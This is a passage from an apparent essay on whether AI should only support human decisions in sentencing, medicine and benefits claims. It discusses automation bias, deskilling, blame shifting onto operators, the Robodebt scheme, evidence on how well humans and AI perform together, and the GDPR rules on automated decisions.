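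A recommendation may influence even a judge who rejects it. Green cites simulated pretrial and sentencing decisions in which judges, law students and laypeople gave risk more weight relative to other considerations after seeing a risk score. A judge could disagree with the score for the first offender and still think more about reoffending, and less about the child, than she would have without it.

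### Whether skill fades

A reviewer can catch an error only if she could have done the work herself. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published evidence that doctors may lose this ability. They studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

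This study was not randomized, and a change in the patients or the season might explain some of the drop. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

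| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first period and the last. Some of the inexperienced doctors did only a few examinations in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

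Both studies may be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers tested them again, but the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a support role, because a reviewer works with the AI every day and the agency would never take it away for long enough for her skill to recover.

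Shannon Vallor has the same worry about moral skills. People learn to be fair and compassionate through practice, so a judge who always starts from a proposed sentence may get worse at weighing a child's home against public safety. In *A Philosophical Approach to Judicial AI*, Iannuccilli draws on Vallor to argue that users may come to see themselves as merely carrying out a system's decisions. Nobody has measured the loss of moral skill as Budzyń and colleagues measured the loss of clinical skill, and it would be hard to find a measure comparable to their adenoma count.

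### Feeling responsible

Some experimental evidence bears on the "mere executor" worry. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. The drone got into trouble ten times, for example in bad weather, and each time the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one of the six available, depending on the group. In the final round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

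Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than everybody else. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Having two actions instead of six made no significant difference. Participants in every group could also reject all the actions, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and Faas and colleagues think this was not a real choice because it could not save the drone. An official whose screen offers only "approve" and "send back for later" is in a similar position.

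The participants were volunteers doing a toy task, and people can feel responsible without being responsible. No one could have prevented the last crash, yet people who had two or more options felt more responsible for it, presumably because they thought another choice might have worked. A designer could exploit this by adding a second button that does nothing useful. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which would make the examiner feel guilty about rulings she had no power to change.

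The experiment also shows why an agency might want to restrict the options of the person signing off. The simulated AI was always right in the first nine rounds, so the drone did best when people had only one option and therefore nothing to decide. Giving them two or four options brought no improvement over six.

### Who takes the blame

An official who barely controls a decision may still be punished for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors,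 the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to take over. They stalled the aircraft, and their mistakes drew much of the attention afterwards.

Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system had matched him to a suspect, although the match was clearly wrong. The companies that made the technology blamed its users. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", and reported that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. By the chief's own account, the system gave a wrong answer 96% of the time.

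The detective deserves some blame, since he could have checked. The pilots made mistakes too, so Elish's idea shouldn't be used to excuse operators altogether, as it sometimes is. But it was unfair that the blame stopped with the detective and the pilots. The chief had chosen to use a tool he knew was unreliable, and the vendors had sold it.

Jia, Sharma and Habli's warning about "liability sinks" suggests that medicine may be heading the same way. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) reports that American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Christopher Myers of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*, says expecting doctors to understand and apply AI perfectly is like expecting pilots to design their aircraft while flying it.

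An examiner who signs a refusal without reading it serves as a crumple zone, because a tribunal can summon her and the agency can discipline her. But she cannot explain why this claim failed, and that explanation was the reason for having a person decide. Her signature hardly expresses her view of the case either, since she would have signed whichever way the ruling went. The agency could have appeared before the tribunal and paid the claimant without her, so the signature adds little except a person to blame.

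### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, others stress the official's discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" human involvement. Most of the evidence he reviews suggests that people cannot do the checking these policies rely on. He argues that if the checking doesn't work, the rule reassures the public about a system that may be too flawed to use, and shifts the blame from the managers who chose it to the staff who operate it.

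He illustrates this with *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because there is no point in using a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

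This is a fair criticism of the court's reasoning, but less damaging to support roles in general. A judge can, without contradiction, treat a score as one reason among several that tips the balance in a few close cases and settles none by itself. Green's stronger point is that the score has to be good enough to tip the balance, and that a judge's involvement does not make it good enough.

An agency can promote an algorithm as reliable, then play down its role when criticized. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion" for staff to review.

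Green wants agencies to justify publicly why an algorithm belongs in a decision at all, and to produce evidence that the planned human review works before they rely on it. He does not conclude that governments should let the algorithm decide alone. Where a decision calls for a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would leave it entirely to people. His argument counts against treating a signature as a safeguard, but it is compatible with giving the most contextual decisions to a person.

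### How accountable people were before

Critics of Premise 3 can also question whether judges, doctors and officials were ever as accountable as the argument supposes. In 1971 an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, appointed nobody to speak for the girl and signed the petition on the day he received it. Doctors told her they were removing her appendix. She learned the truth after she married and could not become pregnant, and she sued. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that the judge was immune, because American judges do not pay damages for their judicial acts even when they act maliciously or make grave mistakes.

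This sign-off was as empty as one from an official who approves a computer's output without checking it. Judges have immunity because a judge who feared a lawsuit from every losing party might favour whoever was most likely to sue. The system relies on appeals instead. But an appeal helps only people who know about the decision, and nobody had told the girl about this one.

Doctors have no such immunity, but few face consequences for their mistakes. In *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (1991), Localio and colleagues compared about 30,000 New York hospital records from 1984 with malpractice claims. Reviewers judged that negligence had injured 280 of the patients, eight of whom had filed a claim. Most of the claims filed came from patients whose records, in the reviewers' judgment, showed no negligent injury. The figures are old, but American medical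 boards still take serious action against only a few doctors per thousand each year.

From 2015, Australia used a scheme called Robodebt to find welfare recipients who had supposedly been overpaid. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and honestly claimed benefits for the other half. The computer would record his income as A$1,000 in every fortnight, even when he had earned nothing, and he would appear to owe money. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. The new scheme handled about that many a week and left it to recipients to prove the debt wrong.

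The government admitted in court in 2019 that debts calculated this way had no legal basis. It had claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 400,000 people. It later repaid what it had collected, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, condemned the scheme in 2023 and referred several people for possible further action. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Those still employed received penalties such as reprimands, fines and demotions, but the Public Service Commission could not penalise those who had left. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate the six people referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025 after its own watchdog criticised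 how it was made.

So the institution paid, slowly, and most of the individuals faced few consequences. Robodebt involved no machine learning. People designed it, approved it and defended it for years, and having identifiable humans in charge did not protect the recipients. But the scheme did much of its damage by removing the staff who used to check. In 2017 a compliance officer wrote to the head of her department to warn that the debts were wrong, but she had no power to stop the scheme, and it continued.

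These cases weaken any version of Premise 3 that depends on liability, because judges are not liable for their decisions and doctors seldom are. The cases are weaker evidence against the version that depends on answerability. A sentencing judge usually gives reasons in open court, and a patient can ask the doctor what happened, whether or not anyone ever pays damages. The girl in Indiana had no such chance to get an explanation, but most people would say that the court should have heard her, not that a machine could just as well have replaced the judge. Past failures to hold people to account may be a reason for better review, but they do not by themselves show that a human reviewer is useless.

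### What real review requires

Sterz and colleagues hold that an overseer is effective if and only if she has enough power over the system or its effects to make a difference, enough knowledge of the situation to see what to do, the self-control to decide on a course of action and carry it out, and intentions that fit her role. Boredom or exhaustion can destroy her self-control. These conditions also depend on time and skill, though the definition does not include them, because a rushed or unskilled reviewer will not know enough to act.

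Sterz and colleagues add that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for how she oversees the system. A racist who reviews university applications and deliberately marks down Black candidates meets all three, so he is fully responsible even though his oversight is worthless. In a moral crumple zone, by contrast, a person is blamed for a harm she lacked the power or the knowledge to prevent. If Sterz and colleagues are right, she doesn't deserve that blame, and an employer who creates such a post should take it instead.

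The three cases meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| What the reviewer needs | Judge | Doctor | Claims examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change the outcome | Sets the sentence | Can change the treatment if the patient agrees | Has it on paper, but may need a supervisor's approval |
| Access to the evidence | Hears the offender, but may not know how the score works | Can examine and question the patient | Sees the file, perhaps only as the system summarised it |
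| Time and skill | Usually enough for a contested sentence, much less in a crowded bail court | Short appointments, and skills that routine AI use may weaken | Ten minutes, with little practice at deciding unaided |
| Motive to use them | Gives public reasons and faces appeal, but may fear releasing someone who reoffends | May see the patient again, but risks a claim either way | Has targets for speed and seldom hears how an appeal ended |

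The judge comes closest to meeting the conditions, but she cannot inspect the score, and she fears the one mistake that would reach the newspapers. A court can address the first problem by refusing to use a tool whose makers will not explain it. The doctor meets the conditions when she knows the patient and has formed her own view before she looks at the recommendation. She is less likely to meet them at the end of a long shift, when there is an alert on the screen and she is worried about a lawsuit.

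Several changes would help the examiner. The agency could hide the recommendation until she has recorded a provisional view. Green counts this among the more promising ideas, though Sterz and colleagues note that people tend to like a system less when it makes them think first. The agency could require the same written reasons when she agrees as when she overrides, so that agreeing is no longer easier. It could also tell her how appeals turn out, since she can't take responsibility for mistakes she doesn't know about.

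Counting overrides is a poor way to check whether human sign-off works. Some official guidance treats constant agreement with the machine as a sign that nobody is really deciding. But if the system is right about 97 claims in 100, a perfect examiner would agree with it 97 times in 100, and counting overrides would not reliably distinguish her from an examiner who never opened a file. A better check would be to slip in a few test files with recommendations known to be wrong and see whether she notices.

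All this takes more than the ten minutes the agency has for each file. If an agency cannot give its examiners the means to judge, it would do better to admit that the system is making the decisions and hold its operations director accountable for them than to have examiners sign off on rulings they did not make.

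## What a support-only rule costs in accuracy and access

An examiner with enough time, good evidence and every reason to use them can still add to an agency's mistakes if she overrules the system's correct recommendations more often than she corrects its wrong ones. Premise 4 is that such losses do not outweigh what people gain from keeping AI in a support role, and this becomes harder to defend as AI systems improve.

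The best-known version of this objection is an August 2026 opinion essay in *JAMA*, an American medical journal. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with his research fellow Abe Baker-Butler, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, and Khosla's son Neal, who runs a virtual clinic called Curai Health. They argue that AI already matches or beats doctors at several mental tasks, including history-taking, diagnosis and recommending treatment, and that where AI alone does better than doctors alone, a doctor who corrects it will probably make care worse. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes their conclusion that "as AI improves, having humans in the loop will likely worsen patient care". They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

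Most of the evidence listed in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) comes from prepared cases. Google's research system AMIE questioned patients in 159 simulated consultations. Physician judges favourably rated how it drew out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for doctors. OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. A Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet they would normally use. One trial involved real patients, who had type 2 diabetes. Those who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI system reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while those under ordinary care took more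 than 56.

High scores on prepared cases can fall sharply when the questions change. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote medical exam questions so that the right answer became "none of the other answers". The questions still required the same medical reasoning, but some leading models lost more than a third of their accuracy.

Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence is simulated, that a few recent studies still found doctors equal or better, and that language models remain unpredictable in some circumstances. They blame the shortage of real-world tests partly on liability, regulation and payment rules, which assume that a human supervises. Emanuel also told Southwick that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI when a power cut or cyberattack takes computers offline.

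Several of them could gain financially from the change they predict. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, notes that Neal Khosla's company would benefit if regulators stopped requiring a human in the loop. Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and was an early investor in OpenAI. Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm that invests in healthcare. These interests are a good reason to check the evidence, but they don't refute it. Doctors' organisations also have an interest, since their members' jobs and incomes are at stake.

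### What happens when people and AI decide together

The essay's main evidence about human reviewers comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations, so that results from different scales can be combined. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

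| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

AI support therefore made people better at these tasks on average. But where AI alone was better than people alone, the pair did worse than AI alone. One research team tested two tasks with the same experimental design. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. On classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer becomes less useful when the AI becomes better than she is at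 the task.

These experiments tested older systems, and many of the participants were students or people paid to do online tasks, not professionals. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments may not resemble how organisations actually use AI.

The experiments also gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers that reported them and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With this feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than whichever was better alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though neither result was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its advice (+0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).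 No experiment had varied the feedback itself, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. But a claims examiner who never hears how appeals end works without feedback, as participants did in the studies with the worst results.

Emanuel and his co-authors also cite a 2025 review by Liu and colleagues of 52 clinical studies. According to Medical Economics, it found that teams of physicians and AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor beat the better of the two. This is weaker evidence than they need, because a doctor who fails to improve on AI's results has not necessarily made them worse. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which also summarises the review, adds that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, and that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment instead of receiving it as a hand-off.

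Newer trials with language models had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, though GPT-4 alone did well. In their 2025 trial on managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not clearly beat the model alone. In the latest trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own reached 85% accuracy, those who saw it afterwards reached 82%, and those using conventional resources reached 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over both groups using AI could have been due to chance.

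These trials are good evidence that doctors do better with AI than without it, but weaker evidence that AI does better alone than with doctors. People sometimes add a good deal when the task is writing rather than choosing between options. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, healthcare professionals rated explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 85% of AI drafts revised by physicians earned one of the top scores for medical validity, compared with 65% of explanations written by physicians alone and 53% of those written by AI alone.

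### What happens with real patients

The best evidence that AI support improves real care comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or by radiologists using AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. False alarms did not rise significantly. The AI group also had 12% fewer cancers that appeared between screenings, but this difference may be due to chance.

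*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI in the MASAI trial supported the radiologists' decisions and also determined how many of them read each scan. Scans with low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist, and those with high risk went to two. MASAI did not test AI reading alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for the radiologist. AI's accuracy has varied so much between studies that a screening programme can't assume it will perform as well locally as it did in a study.

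In a reply to critics on the physician Robert Wachter's blog, Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite contrary evidence from a study of real patients. According to *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), the study covered 461 virtual visits in which an AI system questioned the patient online and recommended treatment. The doctor then saw the patient and could read the recommendation. Expert judges rated 77% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, against 67% of the doctors' decisions. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the study covered only simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and that the AI declined to make a recommendation in 21% of cases. If the AI worked autonomously, someone would still have to treat those patients.

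The judges also rated only decisions, and higher-rated decisions do not necessarily make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which AI support improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed.

Autonomous care also depends on what patients tell the system. In an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues, language models that received a full written case named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. When members of the public acted out the same cases with the models' help, they identified a relevant condition in about a third of cases at most. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that these people were describing somebody else's illness. They think a real sufferer would not have changed "the worst headache" of their life into a "bad headache", as one participant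 did. The objection is fair, but real patients also play down symptoms and leave out what embarrasses them. The study therefore shows how much prepared cases can overstate a system's performance, though it doesn't show that autonomous AI would fail.

In ordinary practice it is often hard to tell whether an override was right. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 American radiologists over more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but only 12% by the second year. Some rejected half of them, and others almost none. When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot in 54% of the later scans. Many of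 the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment can dissolve a clot within weeks, and patients who have a second scan may not be typical. The drop in rejections is also ambiguous, because the radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI or just begun deferring to it.

### When a reviewer reduces errors

Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly reverses a share *w* of the correct decisions. The errors she misses make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all decisions, and the errors she adds make up (1 − *e*)*w*, so the combined error rate is:

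*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Without her, the error rate is *e*. Review helps only if she removes more errors than she adds, which requires *ec* to be greater than (1 − *e*)*w*.

Suppose the system at the agency with 100,000 claims a year gets 5% of them wrong. If examiners catch 40% of those 5,000 errors, they correct 2,000 and leave 3,000. If they also wrongly reverse 1% of the 95,000 correct rulings, they add 950 errors, and the total falls from 5,000 to 3,950. But if they wrongly reverse 4%, they add 3,800, and the total rises to 6,800. At about 2.1%, they introduce as many errors as they correct.

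As the system improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more chances to reverse a correct decision. The table holds *c* at 40% and shows the highest rate at which the reviewer can reverse correct decisions without lowering overall accuracy.

| System's error rate | Highest share of correct decisions she can reverse | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 1 in 10 |
| 10% | 4.4% | 1 in 23 |
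| 5% | 2.1% | 1 in 48 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 1 in 250 |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 1 in 2,500 |

This arithmetic underlies Emanuel's remark to Southwick that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, doctors who correct it are more likely to introduce an error than to find one. Still, review of a very accurate system need not do harm. A careful reviewer might override it only when she finds something as plain as Meehl's broken leg, and then *w* could be close to zero.

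The formula also shows that many defences of clinical intuition leave out false alarms. In Advisory Board's *AI and physicians*, Jolene Ackerson remembers several patients in a neurological intensive care unit whose scans and scores showed no change. She felt that something was wrong and acted on it, and she says each patient would have fared differently if she had not. Her experience suggests that *c* is above zero, but her account leaves out any occasions when she had the same feeling about a patient who was fine. Without a count of those, nobody can tell whether clinicians should act on such feelings more often or less.

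Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with mammograms gives rough estimates of both numbers. For the most experienced radiologists, *c* would be 46% and *w* 18%, so review would help only if the AI erred in more than 28% of cases. This threshold is probably too pessimistic, because the radiologists chose among several categories and experts often disagree about neighbouring ones. But it shows that a reviewer can catch nearly half of a system's errors and still do harm overall.

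A count of errors weights them equally, but some may do more harm than others. Suppose most of the errors that examiners correct are wrongful refusals, which leave sick people without money, while most of those they add are payments to people who do not quite qualify. If examiners correct 2,000 errors and add 3,800, review would still reduce total harm if a corrected error did, on average, more than 1.9 times as much harm as an added one. An agency that wants this trade-off could have its examiners review only refusals.

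### The bail study and its critics

A well-known study of bail from before language models suggested that leaving decisions to people can deprive defendants of a great deal of liberty. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examined about 750,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from the charge and the defendant's record and age.

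Like Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in their later study of overrides, they used the differences between lenient and strict judges. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm choose whom else to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. They then compared how many of those still free had missed court. In their simulation of the whole city, the algorithm cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no rise in missed appearances. The judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

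If these figures are right, many defendants were in jail only because a person was deciding. Critics have since questioned how much the figures show. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed bail decisions in the same city, looking for ones that no reasonable aim or private information could explain, and found that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. This confirms that the problem exists, but it is a more cautious finding than a general failure of judges. The 2018 results also came from a simulation. Kentucky's judges drifted back after getting a real risk tool, which is a reason not to expect large gains from a support role, but could also be used to argue for letting the algorithm decide alone.

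Another criticism is that an algorithm trained on missed appearances lumps together people who flee and people who forget the date or cannot get time off work. The legal scholar Lauryn Gouldin argued in *Defining Flight Risk* (2018) that courts do the same. For many of these people, jail is the wrong remedy however accurate the prediction. In another New York study, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) found that text-message reminders reduced missed appearances by about 21%. Their defendants faced only minor charges, so the figure is not directly comparable with the algorithm's 24.7%. Still, a court that considers only whom to jail will never discover that a reminder might have been enough.

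### When the alternative is delay or nothing

Comparing AI with a doctor assumes that a doctor is available. A support-only rule can also harm people by making them wait for a doctor, and a count of wrong decisions does not include this harm.

Screening for diabetic eye disease is one of the few areas of medicine in which AI already makes a decision alone. A camera in an ordinary clinic photographs the eye, and the system decides whether to refer the patient, without a specialist reading the picture. In a 2018 trial by Abràmoff and colleagues, one such system detected 87% of patients who had more than mild disease, missing about 13 in 100, and correctly cleared 91% of the others. A specialist who made no mistakes but saw only half the patients would leave about 50 in 100 affected patients undetected, and would have to see more than 87% of patients to detect more cases than the system.

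Autonomous AI can greatly increase the share of patients who have their eyes examined. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an autonomous AI eye examination during their usual clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist, with some education about why it mattered. Everyone in the AI group was examined, while 22% of the referral group saw a specialist within six months. A rule that only a person may decide whom to refer would have left most of these patients unexamined.

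The shortage in breast screening is less extreme. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries struggle to keep this up because they have too few experienced readers. In those countries, the 44% saving in reading workload in MASAI could matter more than the extra cancers found. AI stayed in a support role in that trial, so the need for access is not always an argument for letting AI decide alone.

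Waiting also harms people who apply for benefits. The US Government Accountability Office (2020) counted about 110,000 people who died between 2008 and 2019 before receiving a final decision on a disability appeal. Many were already very ill, so the delay did not necessarily cause their deaths, but those who qualified died without money they were legally owed. If an AI system had granted the clear cases in a day, officials could have reached the others sooner.

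Defenders of a support-only rule can reply that shortages are partly a political choice. If a government can always send a machine to a poor district, it has less reason to train doctors who will work there, and people with money will keep their doctors while everyone else gets software. This danger is a good reason to treat AI-only care as a stopgap and to keep training staff. But it is a weak reason to refuse a patient the examination today, since she cannot wait for a doctor who might come in ten years.

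### Whether accuracy settles the matter

Every number in the error formula depends on an agreed right answer. A biopsy can usually confirm whether a scan shows cancer, but researchers have no such answer for whether a frail patient should accept a shorter life with a clear head. If they score treatment by whether it follows the guidelines, they will count a doctor who departs from them because she knows what her patient wants as having spoiled a correct decision, which makes her share *w* look worse than it is. Medical Economics reports that Emanuel and his co-authors compare medicine with chess, where by 2017 computers alone had surpassed the best teams of people and computers. That comparison fits choices like the frail patient's poorly, because chess players agree on what counts as winning.

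This reply applies to fewer decisions than its defenders may want. Much of medicine consists of factual questions, such as whether a drug will damage the kidneys, and a doctor who gets them wrong harms the patient whatever the patient values. Wachter accepts that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and management when it has well-organized facts, but he objects that doctors do other things too. He compares them to a hotel doorman, whose employer may replace him with an automatic door and only then learn what else he did for guests. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman causes no deaths, whereas American doctors make a wrong diagnosis in about 12 million cases a year. They are right that comfort and conversation cannot excuse a deadly error, but a hospital could let AI read scans and still keep doctors for their other work.

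Errors also differ in how they are spread. Twenty overworked examiners make mistakes for different reasons, so a claimant refused by one might succeed with another. When one AI system decides every claim, it refuses everybody who resembles the woman with the relapsing illness, and will refuse her again if she reapplies. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that the real wrong in arbitrary algorithms is shutting a person out altogether by refusing them everywhere, since a single arbitrary refusal may be only bad luck. Using several models may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes,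 even when different companies had built them.

A human reviewer whose weaknesses differ from the model's may catch errors that a second model might repeat. Average accuracy doesn't measure this benefit. But repeated errors are also easier to find and fix. Once somebody notices that the system misreads missed appointments, the agency can correct it and reopen every affected claim, which it could not do for errors that twenty tired people made for unrelated reasons. Repeated errors are most dangerous when nobody looks for patterns, or when they affect so few people that a good overall score hides them.

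The most ambitious reply is that some values may not be traded for accuracy at all. English courts already accept this for evidence extracted by torture, which they exclude even if it is true and would convict a murderer. A defender of human judgment could argue that sentencing by machine should also be ruled out, because it fails to treat the offender as a person. The comparison is strained, however. Torture is a terrible wrong from which the court refuses to profit, and a correct sentence from a machine does not obviously wrong anyone to a similar degree. Defenders of this view must also explain why offenders may not waive the protection, as Susienka would let them.

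### How many extra errors to accept

Defenders of the support-only rule should be able to say how much extra error they would accept, or at least how they would decide. In the worse of the two cases at the claims office, human review adds 1,800 errors a year and raises each claimant's chance of a wrong decision from 5% to 6.8%. It is hard to see why claimants who didn't yet know whose claim would go wrong would accept that extra risk to have an examiner spend ten minutes on each file. Most of them would never meet the examiner, who might be able to tell them little about the ruling. If the extra risk were a tenth of a percentage point and each claimant got a real hearing, many might accept it.

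It also matters whether someone can undo the error. A claimant who wins her appeal gets her money, though late. A patient whose doctor overrules a correct warning about a cancer may not get another chance, so a defender of the support-only rule should accept far fewer extra errors in such cases. Patients who know the accuracy figures can also decide for themselves how much accuracy to give up for a human decision. A defendant has no such choice, and in sentencing people often dispute how many errors there are, because two good judges may reasonably pass different sentences. The accuracy lost by having a human decide is therefore hardest to measure in sentencing, and a defender of the rule can more easily argue that the loss is worth accepting.

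A permanent bar would apply even to a system that made no errors. Every override on a question with a right answer would then be a mistake. Examiners who reversed 4% of rulings would cause 4,000 errors a year, and those who reversed 1% would cause 1,000. The agency could reduce these errors by telling examiners to override less, but examiners who never overrode would only be signing off on the machine's decisions. For questions with a right answer, the more accurate the system becomes, the harder it is for a reviewer to exercise her own judgment without harming the people she is supposed to protect.

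## Rules that reserve decisions to people, and arrangements that do not

Several governments already have rules on who may make high-stakes decisions. Some reserve these decisions for a person, while others let an AI system make them as long as somebody can step in afterwards or pay for the harm. Many of the rules do not make clear how much a person has to do before the decision counts as theirs.

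### Automated decisions in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR* lists three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

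A benefits agency could hardly rely on consent, because claimants who need the money are in no position to refuse. It would need a law that authorises automation, and Germany has two such laws. The general law on administrative procedure lets an authority issue a ruling entirely by machine if a statute permits this and the authority has no discretion in the matter. A separate law allows automated rulings on social benefits if nothing about the individual case calls for an official. Both laws leave decisions that need contextual judgment to a person. But the second works only if unusual cases are identified, and a system that misreads missed appointments may fail to identify them.

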